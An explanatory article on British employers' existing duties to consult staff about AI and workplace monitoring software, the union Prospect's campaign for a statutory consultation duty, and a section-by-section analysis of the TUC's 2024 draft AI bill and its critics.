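# Prospect's call for a legal duty to consult workers on AI, and the TUC's AI bill

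## What must British employers already do before they bring in AI?

Prospect is a British trade union for scientists, engineers, technology specialists and other professional staff. It wants the law to make employers consult workers before introducing AI or any software that manages people. Great Britain has no single duty of that kind. It has older duties covering redundancies, safety, union bargaining and personal data, and an employer that buys a new system may trigger several of them or hardly any.

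Prospect says it has more than 160,000 members. It negotiates with over 300 employers in fields including energy, defence, telecoms and public services. Its Bectu sector has nearly 40,000 members, who work off stage and behind the camera in broadcasting, film, theatre and live events. Bectu describes itself as the UK's largest union for freelancers. Freelance status matters here because some of the duties below protect only people with a contract of employment.

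The Trades Union Congress (TUC) is a federation of 47 unions, according to its *What we do*. The TUC's *Congress 2026 General Council Report* (2026) lists 5,255,499 members across its unions, including 141,280 in Prospect. The TUC supports its member unions, publishes research and campaigns for legal changes, but it does not bargain with employers. Its rules generally keep it out of a member union's dispute while the usual negotiations might still settle it, unless the union asks for help. So the AI bill that the TUC published in April 2024, which Prospect helped to draft, is a proposal for legislation, not a demand on any particular employer.

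### Four terms

Consultation means that an employer tells workers or their representatives about a plan and considers their views before making the final decision. Negotiation means talks that aim at a documented agreement. Such an agreement between a union and an employer is legally binding only if it is in writing and states that they intend it to be. Some statutes make the distinction less clear by requiring consultation "with a view to reaching agreement", which means the employer must try to reach an agreement but does not have to succeed.

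A recognised union is one that an employer has accepted, or been ordered to accept, as the bargaining partner for a group of staff. Disputes over recognition go to the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent tribunal.

Algorithmic management is the use of automated or partly automated systems to support or replace managers' work, such as allocating shifts or scoring performance. This definition follows *Make Work Pay* (2026), the UK government's July 2026 consultation paper on "workplace monitoring technologies". The government uses that term for digital tools that collect, track, analyse or make decisions from information about workers. Many of these tools contain no AI, but most of the duties below apply to them anyway.

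### Redundancies

The heaviest existing duty concerns job losses. An employer must consult when it proposes to make 20 or more employees redundant at one establishment within 90 days. Consultation must begin at least 30 days before the first dismissal takes effect, or 45 days if the employer proposes 100 or more redundancies. The employer consults representatives of the independent union it recognises for the staff concerned or, if there is none, representatives whom the employees have elected or appointed.

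The talks must cover ways of avoiding the dismissals, reducing their number and softening their consequences. The employer must also give its reasons and its proposed selection method in writing, so one that plans to select people by software score would have to disclose that. The consultation is still about the dismissals. An employer whose new AI system leads it to dismiss 19 people at a single site does not, for now, have to consult anyone in this way.

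An employer that fails to consult properly risks a protective award, which is pay that a tribunal can order for each affected employee. The Employment Rights Act 2025 doubled the maximum from 90 to 180 days' pay for dismissals on or after 6 April 2026, according to the UK government's *Collective Redundancy* guidance. The law firm Linklaters notes that no cap applies to the pay. For someone on £700 a week, the maximum is about £18,000. The UK government's *Factsheet* on the change says it is meant to deter employers who would deliberately avoid consulting.

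The Act also adds a second trigger, which will count redundancies across the whole organisation, not just at one site. The CIPD, the professional body for personnel managers, expects it to take effect in April 2027, with regulations setting the number or percentage of staff.

### The right to ask for consultation

The Information and Consultation of Employees Regulations 2004 come closest to a general right to be consulted. They cover undertakings with 50 or more employees, but only take effect once someone starts the process. The Central Arbitration Committee's *The Information and Consultation Regulations* explains that either the employer starts it or 2% of the employees request it, with a minimum of 15 people and a maximum of 2,500. In most firms the minimum matters more than the percentage, because 15 people are 30% of a workforce of 50, and 2% comes to more than 15 only above 750 employees.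 Employees who don't want the employer to see their names can send their request to the Committee, which checks the names against the staff list and tells the employer only how many there are.

After a valid request, the employer must negotiate an agreement on when and how it will inform and consult employees. If the talks fail or the employer refuses to negotiate, standard provisions take effect. The employer must then consult elected representatives about, among other things, decisions "likely to lead to substantial changes in work organisation". It must give them enough information to study the matter, a meeting with the right level of management and a reasoned response to their opinion. It must also try to reach agreement with them.

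Those words could well cover a system that changes who does what, but they apply less clearly to one that only monitors people doing the same work as before.

An employer that already has an approved agreement covering all its staff can hold a ballot on a request made by fewer than 40% of them. The request needs the support of a majority of those voting and 40% of everyone entitled to vote. If it falls short, employees must wait three years before they try again. Freelancers cannot join a request, because the regulations count only people with contracts of employment and agency workers, who count as part of their agency's workforce.

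If an employer breaks an agreement or the standard provisions, employees or their representatives have three months to complain to the Committee, which can order the employer to comply. They can then ask the Employment Appeal Tribunal to impose a penalty of up to £75,000. Thompsons Solicitors' *Amicus v Macmillan Publishers Ltd* describes how the tribunal fined the publisher £55,000 for a "cavalier attitude" to the regulations. The maximum penalty is the same whether an employer has 60 employees or 60,000, whereas a protective award grows with every employee affected.

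### Health and safety

Only safety law requires employers to consult staff specifically because they are introducing new technology. Prospect's *Digital technology* (2021), a guide for the union's workplace representatives, cites regulations under which employers should consult staff on the health and safety consequences of any new technology they introduce. The union thinks this could include software that monitors people working from home, because such software can put workers under excessive mental stress or push them to rush tasks that are dangerous to rush.

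If the employer recognises a union, it must consult the union's safety representatives under 1977 regulations, which the TUC's *Consultation response to AI White Paper* lists among workers' existing rights. If it does not, it must consult employees under parallel regulations from 1996, which Net Lawman, a supplier of legal documents, summarises as covering five specified items. The Health and Safety Executive or the local council can prosecute an employer that breaches these rules, but workers do not get a protective award.

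The duty covers only the technology's effects on people's health and safety. It does not cover whether a performance score is accurate, or whether the employer needs one, unless the answer bears on stress or injury. The government is also more cautious than Prospect. In its July 2026 paper, it accepts only that employers may have to consult on safety "in some circumstances", and that this may involve monitoring tools.

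### Information for recognised unions

An employer that recognises an independent union must give its representatives, on request, information for bargaining. Under section 181 of the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992, this duty applies if lacking the information would materially impede the union in bargaining and good industrial relations practice would favour disclosing it. According to Prospect, guidance from Acas, the public conciliation service, gives appraisal systems and planned changes in work methods or equipment as examples of what this may include.

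This is a duty to inform, and it covers only the subjects on which the employer recognises the union. It also has exceptions that matter for bought-in software. The employer need not disclose information it received in confidence, which may well include a supplier's account of how its scoring works, and it need not hand over original documents.

Enforcement is slow, and the final remedy is unusual. The union complains to the Central Arbitration Committee, which may first send the parties to Acas. If the Committee upholds the complaint, it gives the employer a deadline of at least a week to comply. If the employer still doesn't comply, the union can complain again and then claim better terms and conditions for the employees concerned. Any terms the Committee awards become part of those employees' contracts.

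### Personal data and automated decisions

Nearly all software used to manage people processes personal data, so data protection law applies to it. An employer needs a clear purpose and a lawful basis, must limit what it collects, and must tell workers, in terms they can understand, how it uses their data. The employer must also carry out a data protection impact assessment if monitoring is intrusive or high-risk, for example because it involves profiling, biometrics or continuous observation. The assessment sets out what the processing is for, whether it is necessary and proportionate, what risks it creates and how the employer will reduce them.

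Prospect's 2021 guide says that, as part of that assessment, employers must inform and consult workers "in all cases where workers' data is extracted". The UK government says only that an assessment typically involves "considering consultation", and it lists consulting workers "where appropriate" among good practices that are not mandatory in themselves.

The government's reading looks safer. Prospect's own checklist for representatives includes a question for employers that have decided not to consult the union, which would make little sense if employers had to consult. The TUC has also asked for a new statutory duty to consult unions on high-risk AI, which suggests that existing law doesn't already require it.

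Separate rules cover decisions that a system makes without meaningful human involvement. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed these rules, so older guides are out of date. It replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the main data protection statute, with Articles 22A to 22D. The old article allowed such decisions only in specified circumstances. The new ones generally permit them if the employer provides safeguards, with tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. If a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, such as dismissal or a lost promotion, that person must be able to get information about it, make representations, obtain human intervention and challenge the outcome. A manager who approves the system's output without considering it does not count as meaningful human involvement. These rights belong to the individual and do not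 give staff a say in whether the employer adopts the system.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law and can impose fines, but workers' complaints may rarely get that far. In its response to the previous government's AI white paper, the TUC reported that the ICO had decided only 84 matters in the preceding year, compared with 11,155 judgments from the employment tribunal in England and Wales. The comparison is rough because the two bodies do different work.

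Other laws limit what an employer may do with the results. Equality law forbids discriminatory decisions, whether a person or a machine makes them, and dismissals must be fair. Workers can win redress under these laws, but it may come after the harm is done. In 2019, Prospect won a settlement for a member after a tribunal ruled that an online promotion test at the Home Office had indirectly discriminated on grounds of race and age.

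### An example: scoring staff by keystrokes

Suppose an office employer with 300 staff buys software that logs keystrokes and gives each person a weekly productivity score. Managers will see the scores at appraisals. The employer plans no redundancies, and its employees have never asked for formal consultation arrangements.

Redundancy law does not apply. It might apply later if the employer proposed to dismiss 20 people and used the scores to choose them, but by then the software would have been running for months.

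The 2004 regulations apply only if 15 employees ask. The employer then has three months to start negotiating, and the negotiations can last six months. If they fail, the standard provisions may not take effect for up to another six months. Employees can therefore wait up to 15 months after their request for an enforceable right, and the timetable does not require the employer to delay installing the software. Even then, the employer could argue that staff are doing the same jobs in the same way, so work organisation has not substantially changed.

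Data protection law applies from the start. Continuous monitoring that profiles individuals clearly warrants an impact assessment, and the employer must tell staff what it collects and how it may use the scores. It must consider consulting them, but may decide not to. Whether the Article 22C safeguards for automated decisions apply depends on how managers use the scores. If managers weigh the scores against what they know of each person's work, the safeguards don't apply. If a low score stops a bonus and nobody really reviews it, they probably do, since an effect on pay is hard to call insignificant.

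The employer should consult on whether constant scoring will cause stress or strain, with safety representatives if it recognises a union and with employees or their representatives if it does not. A recognised union could also demand information about the new appraisal method and try to bargain over it. Without a recognised union, the employer can choose the software, decide what counts as a good score and set the consequences of a bad one, and it has no general duty to consult staff first.

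## What does Prospect ask for, and on what evidence?

Prospect wants the government to create a general duty to consult by enacting the TUC bill in full. That is the first demand in Prospect's *AI and tech at work*, a policy page on the website of its Bectu sector. The page also calls for a right to disconnect, which would let people ignore work messages outside working hours, and cites France, Portugal and Australia as countries that have one. The TUC bill also contains a version of this right. Prospect also wants employers to collect data about workers only with their agreement, and wants workers to own that data. It calls the present law a grey area but does not explain what ownership would allow, such as whether a worker could have an old appraisal score deleted.

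Prospect also says workers should be central to any decision about AI at work, whether an employer, a regulator or the government makes it.

Most of the technologies covered in Prospect's 2021 guide for workplace representatives are ordinary management software. They include location trackers, keystroke loggers, programs that allocate shifts or sift job applicants, customer ratings that end up in staff records, and cameras that try to read emotions. All of them collect data about workers or automate a judgement that a person used to make. Prospect tells representatives to look for those two features because such products aren't always labelled "AI".

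### Consultation, negotiation or consent?

At different times Prospect has asked for consultation, co-determination and bargaining, which would restrict an employer to very different degrees. The 2021 guide called for a legal obligation to consult workers and unions, and for "co-determination" of how employers develop and use technology, which usually means that management and workers' representatives decide jointly. LabourList's *Surveillance isn’t new*, a March 2022 article setting out Prospect's position, argued that unions should bargain over data in the same way as pay.

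In June 2026, delegates at Prospect's national conference passed a motion from the Channel Four branch on generative AI in creative and technical jobs (Prospect, 2026). The motion commits the union to campaign for a statutory right to refuse to use these systems, and to seek a requirement for explicit worker consent in forthcoming legislation.

Suppose a broadcaster wants its video editors to use a generative AI tool. Under a duty to consult, it would have to hear the editors' objections but could then go ahead, whereas the right that the motion seeks would let each editor refuse to use the tool.

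Prospect's own guide gives a reason to doubt that an individual right to refuse would achieve much. It warns that employees can seldom consent freely to the use of their data, because they depend on their employer for work and may fear the consequences of refusing. An editor on a short contract could have the same fear about opting out of an AI tool. An emergency motion carried on the same day called instead for worker data to be "governed collectively". Collective governance would suit workers who are afraid to object alone, but it would also bind those who disagree with their union.

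### How the demand developed

The campaign grew out of home working in the pandemic. Computer Weekly's *Employees overwhelmingly hostile to workplace monitoring tech* reported a 2020 poll for Prospect and the views of Andrew Pakes, then the union's director of communications and research. He told an online panel in June 2020 that employees should help design and test any technology that would monitor their return to work. He also argued that a data protection impact assessment without consultation did not count as an assessment, a stricter reading of the law than the government's.

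By November 2021, Prospect wanted tougher rules. In *New protections needed to stop employer surveillance of remote workers* (2021), it asked the Information Commissioner's Office to ensure that employers always consulted staff about new monitoring technology, and asked the government to consider making it illegal to watch home workers by webcam outside meetings and calls.

The guide followed in December, although Computer Weekly's *Union pushes for collective bargaining around technology and data* dates it to 15 February 2022. In the guide, Prospect explicitly called for a legal duty to consult, even though it told representatives elsewhere in the same document that employers already had one for surveillance technology. The LabourList article was clearer about how existing and new protections related, saying that better enforcement of the existing ones would be a good start but that workers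 needed new ones as well.

In 2023, prime minister Rishi Sunak gave a speech on the risks and opportunities of AI. Prospect's *No review of AI legislation can be effective without proper consultation* criticised it for leaving out the direct effect on jobs and workplaces. Pakes, by then deputy general secretary, said that AI threatened jobs and could worsen prejudice in recruitment and disciplinary decisions, and demanded that the government itself consult unions and workers over any new law.

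### Clancy's case for legislation

When the TUC launched its bill in April 2024, Prospect's general secretary, Mike Clancy, argued more broadly that UK law was inadequate in many ways, but "particularly inadequate in terms of countering management prerogative", an employer's freedom to run the business without anyone else's agreement (Prospect, *TUC launches draft AI Bill to ensure worker voice on AI*, 2024).

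This is a fair description of the law for workers without a recognised union. But a duty to consult would address only part of the complaint, because management would still decide. Ending unilateral decisions would require negotiation or co-determination.

Clancy also said that unions had to train "a new generation of representatives" who could discuss technology and organisational change as confidently as company finances. He suggested that they would otherwise feel overwhelmed. The 2021 guide, by contrast, told representatives that they did not need technical expertise, because new systems raise the same questions of openness and fairness that unions have always dealt with. Representatives can deal with many questions without that expertise, such as who will see a productivity score, but they are more likely to need it when asking whether the score measures productivity. If they cannot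 judge the employer's answer, they will get little from a right to ask.

Amanda Ballantyne, director of the Tech Institute at the US union federation AFL-CIO, told the launch audience that employers lose useful information when they ignore workers, who know which tools are unsafe and which ones they have to work around. Clancy made a similar point about the civil service the following January. Dunton (2025), in *Civil servants 'must have voice' in AI rollout, union chief says*, reported that he backed the government's plan to spread AI through the economy and public services. But he said that technology would work properly only if employers introduced it in consultation with staff.

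Prospect has also sought changes that don't depend on Parliament. In June 2024, its conference called for an AI charter that employers could sign, covering subjects such as job security, training, data privacy and accountability (Prospect, 2024). In January 2026, the government appointed Clancy to a panel of experts advising its new AI and the Future of Work Unit. In Prospect's announcement, *Government appoints Mike Clancy to new AI and future of work panel* (2026), he asked for "a real voice" for the workforce.

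The June 2026 conference pushed the leadership further. Besides the opt-out motion, Prospect (2026) lists motions requiring the union to seek changes to the school curriculum and to press the government to consider a basic income for workers affected by AI job cuts. In *Prospect National Conference 2026*, Clancy (2026) promised members more policy and campaign work on AI. The emergency motion on data, which Prospect (2026) circulated to branches in full, contained a complaint that employers were introducing algorithmic management "with limited transparency or consultation", but no figures on how often this happens.

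### What the surveys show

Prospect's figures come mainly from polls of workers. The polling company Opinium carried out the 2021 poll and another in 2023, which Computer Weekly's *Workers ‘deeply uncomfortable’ with digital surveillance at work* describes. Prospect itself surveyed tech workers in 2022 (Prospect, 2022) and 2025 (Prospect, *Tech Workers Survey, Autumn 2025*, 2025).

| Survey | Who answered | Main results | Source |
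|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Workers; number not given | 66% would be uncomfortable with keystroke monitoring, 76% with electronic tracking and 80% with cameras | Computer Weekly |
| Autumn 2021 | Workers; number not given | 32% said their employer monitored them, up from 24% in April; 13% of home workers reported camera monitoring, up from 5% | Prospect |
| Summer 2022 | 376 tech workers, both members and non-members | About 20% reported monitoring; 11% were very sure what data their employer collected and why | Prospect |
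| 2023 | More than 1,100 tech workers | 71% would be uncomfortable with wearable location trackers and 62% with automated hiring and promotion decisions; 45% believed they would not be consulted on new technology | Computer Weekly |
| August 2025 | Just over 250 tech workers, mostly members | 30% said their employer used digital surveillance tools; 27% said it governed AI effectively and 44% disagreed | Prospect |

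These surveys are reasonable evidence that monitoring is common, but they don't establish exactly how common. A separate poll for the TUC in March 2022 found that 60% of workers had experienced some form of monitoring, which suggests that the results depend heavily on the question asked. Workers can also report only the monitoring they know about. The best evidence of growth is the rise from 24% to 32% between the two 2021 polls. That rise would be very unlikely to be due to chance if each poll reached about 1,000 people, but Prospect did not give the sample sizes in its release. The difference between 20% in 2022 and 30% in 2025 is much weaker evidence, because the surveys were small and covered different groups of people. Prospect urged caution about the 2025 results, which came mostly from its own members and underrepresented small firms.

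The evidence on attitudes is stronger, since large majorities disliked intrusive monitoring in both 2020 and 2023. In the autumn 2021 poll, 52% wanted to ban webcam monitoring of remote workers and another 28% wanted it heavily regulated. The LabourList article wrongly reported this as 80% in favour of a ban. According to Prospect's launch release for the guide, 66% of workers polled in late 2021 wanted a human to review decisions made by AI, while 13% were comfortable with no review. Only half said they understood AI well.

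Prospect's current policy page uses some of this material loosely. It says 58% of workers want regulation of generative AI at work, without naming a source. The figure matches the 2023 poll, but Computer Weekly describes that poll's respondents as technology workers, not workers in general. The page also says 20% of employers track workers online or plan to. That figure matches a November 2020 YouGov survey cited in Prospect's guide, so it may be six years old.

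The surveys offer very little evidence about consultation itself. The 45% in the 2023 poll were predicting what would happen, and some may have been wrong. In 2022, Prospect said its findings laid bare a "lack of consultation on monitoring", but the figure it gave was the 11% who were very sure what data their employer held. An employer can consult representatives and still leave most staff unsure about the details, or explain everything clearly without asking anyone's opinion.

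The most relevant finding, from the 2021 poll, is that union members were twice as likely as non-members to be consulted on new technology. Prospect did not give the percentage for either group in its release. Union members may also be more likely to work for large or public employers, which might consult staff anyway. None of the surveys compared workplaces that consulted staff with those that did not, so they cannot show whether consultation leads to less stress, fairer decisions or better software.

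### What unions have won by negotiation

The guide gives representatives questions they can ask without waiting for a new law, while an employer is carrying out a data protection impact assessment. It advises them to ask why the employer wants the data, where it comes from and what risks it creates for individuals and for the workforce as a group. It also tells them to ask whether an outside company will process the data, whether the data will go overseas and how the employer will tell the union about a breach. For automated systems, the guide suggests asking what outcome the system is meant to optimise and how it affects different groups of workers.

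The next step is a technology agreement, a negotiated set of rules for introducing new systems. Prospect recommends a four-stage method that the Institute for the Future of Work, a research body, developed with the union Community. The employer and union identify the technology and its purpose, assess its effects on work, discuss them and agree a plan. Prospect says a good agreement involves the union from planning and purchase through to later reviews. It should also limit surveillance, prevent data collected for one purpose from being used for another, and provide retraining for people whose jobs change. In an office that wanted to log keystrokes, such an agreement could involve the union before the employer bought the software and keep the resulting scores out of appraisals.

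Prospect has negotiated over technology at several employers without a law requiring them to reach a deal. Its members at BT Group set up a sub-committee on data rights, which obtained assurances and rules on how the company uses monitoring data and how it uses machine learning to redesign workflows. Important issues were still unresolved when the guide came out. At the Maritime and Coastguard Agency, managers wanted ship surveyors and inspectors to use new technology, work more flexibly and be easier to contact. Prospect negotiated an agreement that tied these changes to significantly higher pay for professional staff.

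A third case fits Ballantyne's argument about workers' knowledge. The Animal and Plant Health Agency introduced software that set which farms field staff visited and in what order. The Prospect branch worried that managers would also use it to monitor performance. The agency eventually dropped the system because staff planned their visits more efficiently without it. The guide does not say that the union's objections led to this decision, but consulting staff before introducing the software might have revealed the problem.

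So a new statute is not essential where a union is well organised and the employer is willing to deal with it. But BT and the two agencies are large organisations with established Prospect members, and a guide meant to encourage representatives will naturally feature successes. The guide also reports that, during the pandemic, some employers put GPS tracking on work phones without consulting staff or the union, and others began using data from productivity software in performance reviews, also without consultation.

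A legal duty to consult workers would make the most difference where no union is strong enough to insist on talks. Prospect made this point about the tech industry in 2021, when it linked intrusive monitoring to remote work, young workforces and low union membership. Its Tech Workers Branch had about 3,000 members in 2025, while some estimates put the UK tech workforce in the millions.

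## How would the TUC bill make consultation compulsory?

The TUC bill would give employers two overlapping duties: to discuss a written risk assessment directly with the workers affected, and to consult those workers' union or elected representatives. Both duties would apply even if staff had not made a request, the employer did not recognise a union and no one was losing their job. But they would apply only when an employer used AI to make or support significant decisions about people, so they would not cover much workplace technology.

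### Who wrote the bill?

The lawyers Robin Allen KC and Dee Masters drafted the bill for a taskforce that the TUC set up in September 2023. The TUC's partners were a Cambridge University research centre and the AI Law Consultancy at Cloisters Chambers, which is Allen and Masters' practice. An advisory committee commented on successive drafts and met three times, the last in February 2024. The TUC's *The AI Bill project* (2024) lists 16 organisations on the committee, including Prospect and four other unions, the industry body techUK and the CIPD. MPs from several parties also took part.

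Prospect says it contributed to drafting the bill, by which it means that it commented on a text others wrote. The TUC warns readers not to attribute the bill's policy to committee members unless they have endorsed it. Prospect has endorsed it by asking the government to enact the bill in full. techUK and the CIPD also have seats on the committee, but this isn't evidence that either wants a legal duty to consult workers.

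The idea had already reached Parliament in May 2023, when the Labour MP Mick Whitley introduced a bill based on the TUC's 2021 manifesto on AI. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Workers’ Rights)* (2023) records his plan for a statutory duty to "meaningfully consult" employees and unions before introducing AI into the workplace. Whitley said he was realistic about the bill's chances, and it never became law. As he described it, the duty would have covered any AI an employer brought in, while Allen and Masters chose a narrower duty.

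The TUC published the bill on 18 April 2024, along with a YouGov poll from earlier that month. Of 1,451 working adults, 69% agreed that employers should have to consult staff before introducing new technologies such as AI. Larger majorities opposed using AI to decide who gets hired (77%) or fired (86%). YouGov weighted the results to represent UK adults, so they are a better guide to general opinion than Prospect's surveys of tech workers. But YouGov asked about consultation without mentioning cost or delay, and described a much broader duty than the one in the bill.

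### What would trigger the duties?

The *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill* (Allen and Masters, 2024) attaches most of the employer's obligations to "high-risk decision-making". Sections 5 and 6 define this as any decision about employees, workers or jobseekers that an AI system makes or supports, if it could have legal or similarly significant effects on them.

Because the bill covers decisions that AI "supports", it would still apply when a manager genuinely reviews the system's output. The current safeguards for automated decisions no longer apply once that happens. The drafters' explanatory notes give the example of a bank that uses AI to rank its staff. The bank would have to comply even though a manager can move people up or down the list before setting bonuses.

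Schedule 2 lists activities that count as high-risk unless the employer proves otherwise. They include recruitment, pay, working hours, discipline, dismissal, performance assessment and tracking people's movements. The final item in the schedule's list extends to "other acts or omissions consequential to employment", which could cover almost anything an employer does that affects its staff.

The notes also give examples of what the bill would and wouldn't cover. A supermarket that used AI to set shift times from footfall and weather would be covered, even if the system held no data about individual employees. A bottle factory that used AI to decide how many bottles to make would not be covered, provided the result didn't change anyone's shifts. Nor would a firm that only filtered data in a spreadsheet.

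### What would the employer have to do?

The process would start with a Workplace AI Risk Assessment (WAIRA), which section 14 requires the employer to complete before any high-risk decision-making. The assessment must describe the system and its supply chain, its purpose, the logic behind its decisions and the data it will use. It must also explain how the employer will check the system's accuracy, assess the risks to workers' rights under safety, equality, human rights and data protection law, and set out measures to remove those risks. The employer may leave out anything that is not reasonably practicable to include.

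The employer would have to repeat the assessment at least once a year while it used the system. Later assessments would also cover wrong decisions, harm at work, effects on different groups and how often a human reviewer had changed the outcome. In one of the drafters' examples, a warehouse uses AI to flag unsafe behaviour. After a year, a manager checks 10% of the alerts against CCTV, records how many were false and looks at whether they affected some groups more than others.

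Section 15 would then require the employer to consult its workers directly. The employer must share the WAIRA with them, listen to their concerns and discuss how to remove or change anything harmful. It must take those concerns into account at least one month before high-risk decision-making begins, and repeat the process every 12 months. Legitimate concerns include well-being and any loss of "human connection" with the employer.

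Section 39 also requires employers to consult workers through representatives. It follows redundancy law, but without the threshold of 20 people. As in that law, the employer must consult a recognised independent union if there is one. If not, the employer can choose between existing staff representatives who have authority to deal with the matter and new ones elected for this consultation. Talks must start "in good time", and at least a month before use. They must be held "with a view to reaching agreement" and repeated every year.

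The employer would have to give the representatives, in writing, the same categories of information as the WAIRA contains, plus a copy of its register of AI systems. It would also have to give them suitable facilities and access to the affected employees. If staff failed to elect anyone within a reasonable time, the employer would have to give the information to each affected employee instead.

Section 38 gives unions a separate right to the data that an employer collects about their members and uses, or plans to use, for AI decisions. The employer has two months to reply and must anonymise the data unless members agree otherwise in writing. Members can opt out, and a request can cover no more than the previous 52 weeks. The employer does not have to recognise the union, so a union with a few members at a firm that refuses to bargain with it could still request the data.

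The rest of the bill goes well beyond consultation. People could ask for a written explanation of a harmful high-risk decision and for a human to reconsider it. Employers could not use emotion recognition to anyone's detriment in high-risk decisions. In discrimination claims about AI, employers would have to prove that no discrimination occurred, but they would have a defence if they had properly audited a bought-in system. Employees would also gain the right to disconnect, except in an emergency or where a collective or workforce agreement provided otherwise.

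### What if the employer ignored the rules?

Anyone personally affected could complain to an employment tribunal about a missing WAIRA or a failure to consult directly. The normal time limit would be six months. The employer would have to prove that it had complied, which would help workers who cannot see what happened inside the company. Allen and Masters point out that each side in a tribunal ordinarily pays its own costs, whoever wins.

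The tribunal could award compensation, including for injured feelings, and recommend steps for the employer to take within a year. One of the drafters' sample recommendations is to stop using a system whose main parameters the employer cannot explain. An employer that culpably ignored a recommendation would have to pay more.

A breach could also count against the employer in a later unfair dismissal claim. If an employer dismissed someone mainly through "unfair reliance" on high-risk decision-making, the dismissal would be automatically unfair, even in the employee's first week. In judging this, the tribunal would have to consider whether the employer had carried out the WAIRA and consulted staff directly.

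If an employer failed to consult a union under section 39, the union could complain to the tribunal, which could compensate the affected employees. But section 39 does not provide for recommendations, so a union that wanted the tribunal to recommend changing or withdrawing the system would also need an affected worker to bring a claim under section 15.

The Act would take effect two years after Parliament passed it, unless ministers brought parts of it into force at another time. Ministers could also exempt employers with fewer than 10 employees from some of the duties, including the WAIRA and direct consultation. The list of duties they could waive omits section 39, surely by mistake, so a firm with eight employees might be exempt from consulting its staff directly but still have to arrange an election for representatives.

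### An example: a scoring tool due on 1 September

Suppose an employer with a recognised union buys an AI tool that will score each employee's performance out of ten, and managers will use the scores in appraisals. Performance assessment is on the Schedule 2 list, so the employer must comply unless it can prove that the scores could have no significant effect. The employer wants to start using the tool on 1 September.

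| Date | What would happen under the bill |
|---|---|
| 1 June | The union must have requested its members' data by now to be sure of receiving it by 1 August |
| 1 August | The employer must have completed the WAIRA, shared it with staff and taken their concerns into account; talks with the union must have begun |
| 1 September | The employer may start scoring, with or without the union's agreement |
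| 1 December | The employer must have entered the tool in its register |
| 1 February | Normal deadline for a worker to complain that the employer missed the 1 August deadline for direct consultation |
| 1 September, a year after launch | The employer must have reassessed the tool and consulted both staff and the union again |

The timing of the two duties is awkward. The employer must finish consulting its staff by 1 August, but it could wait until that day to first meet the union. A sensible employer would talk to both in June or July, while it could still act on what they said.

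Suppose the union objects that the tool rewards people for closing cases quickly and so penalises anyone who takes the difficult ones. The employer must consider this and try to reach agreement. It might adjust the scores for difficulty, or keep them out of bonus decisions for the first year. If the employer has genuinely tried to reach agreement and still disagrees, it can launch the tool unchanged.

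A union that first hears about the tool when talks open on 1 August may have to argue without the data. If it asks for the data that day, the employer can wait until 1 October to reply, and by then the tool will have been scoring people for a month.

### Where the text falls short

Because the employer would keep the final say, the bill would not end the unilateral decisions that Clancy criticised at its launch.

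The bill also doesn't tie consultation to the purchase of a system. A tribunal might decide that "in good time" meant talks should have started earlier, but the only fixed deadlines depend on when the system starts making or supporting decisions. An employer could sign a three-year contract in March and consult in July, when changing its mind would be expensive. Prospect's guide recommends involving the union from the planning and purchase stages.

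Section 39 protects only employees, meaning people with a contract of employment or apprenticeship. Section 15 also covers other workers who personally do work for an employer, unless the employer is a client or customer of their business. Some of Bectu's freelancers would qualify, so their employer would have to consult them directly but not through representatives. Freelancers who are truly in business on their own account would get neither kind of consultation. Jobseekers could demand explanations and human review, but employers would not have to consult them. If a recruitment tool affected only outside applicants, the employer might have no one to consult.

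The bill's largest gap is AI that does people's work. Suppose a broadcaster introduces a generative tool that edits video. The tool may change the editors' jobs completely, but the bill probably wouldn't apply if it doesn't inform decisions about the editors themselves. The bottle factory example supports this reading. The bill would cover the broadcaster's later use of AI to choose whom to make redundant, but not the earlier decision to automate the editing. This kind of technology prompted the motion that Prospect's Channel Four branch brought in 2026, and Whitley's broader duty would have covered it.

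The bill may also not cover simpler management software. It defines an AI system as one that "infers" from its input how to generate outputs, and a program that adds up keystrokes by a fixed formula arguably doesn't infer anything. The drafters' examples include a tool that counts keystrokes and an absence system that triggers warnings automatically, but the drafters seem to assume that both contain AI. Employers would have a strong incentive to argue that such tools fall outside the definition.

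The bill's other faults are drafting errors or blanks. It gives the maximum compensation as "£xx", which ministers would fill in through regulations. Until they do, nobody can tell whether breaking the rules would cost an employer more than following them. Section 20 takes the maximum penalty for an employer that ignores a recommendation from the Data Protection Act 2018, but section 44 has another "£xx".

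Section 39 of the bill inserts the duty to consult representatives into the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 as section 198C. The enforcement clause lets unions complain about breaches of sections 198A and 198B, which are existing provisions on redundancies. Read literally, the clause provides no remedy for breach of the new duty.

An employer may leave the system's logic out of the WAIRA if including it is not reasonably practicable. The separate duty to disclose that logic to representatives has no such exception, because the clause on special circumstances doesn't mention that duty. This is a subtler slip, but it could matter to software suppliers. Existing law, by contrast, lets an employer withhold from a union information that the employer received in confidence.

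Parliament's drafters could correct these mistakes quickly. Extending the bill to generative tools or purchasing decisions would require a change of policy, which the government would not make simply by enacting the bill "in full", as Prospect demands.

### What did employers' lawyers object to?

The law firm CMS's *Is the UK's "pro-innovation" approach to AI regulation sustainable?* (2024), published the day after the bill, described the definition of high-risk as broad and warned of a substantial administrative burden. The criticism is persuasive because Schedule 2 covers much of ordinary personnel management and the employer must prove any exception.

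In their notes on the bill, Allen and Masters partly address the concern about the burden on employers. They observe that many employers already carry out risk assessments for safety or equality. They say the two-year delay would give time to prepare, and the power to exempt the smallest firms would avoid overburdening them. They also suggest that government guidance on what counts as high-risk might address routine decisions under close human control, or decisions that follow a process agreed with a recognised union. If such guidance relaxed the rules for agreed processes, employers would have a practical reason to negotiate. But Allen and Masters don't estimate the cost of compliance. A supermarket chain could spread the work of one assessment across thousands of staff. A firm with 12 employees would have to cover the same headings, although guidance could allow it a simpler form.

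CMS also asked whether legislation might come too early, before anyone knew what AI could do. The bill would let ministers update its main definitions by order, after consulting employers' and workers' organisations at least every two years. Companies could also test new systems in a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which specified rules do not apply. *Draft law calls for protections at work when employers use AI* (2024), by the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, the taskforce's Cambridge partner, cites the sandboxes as evidence that the bill would not inhibit innovation. This claim is too confident, because a sandbox would help only the companies that joined one.

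CMS called the right to disconnect slightly incongruous in a bill about AI. Reed Smith, another law firm, noted that the right was not specific to AI and went further than Labour's own proposal. The TUC says it would guard against AI making work more intense. The explanatory notes justify it by people's need for rest and recreation, which is a good argument for the right but doesn't explain why it belongs in this bill.

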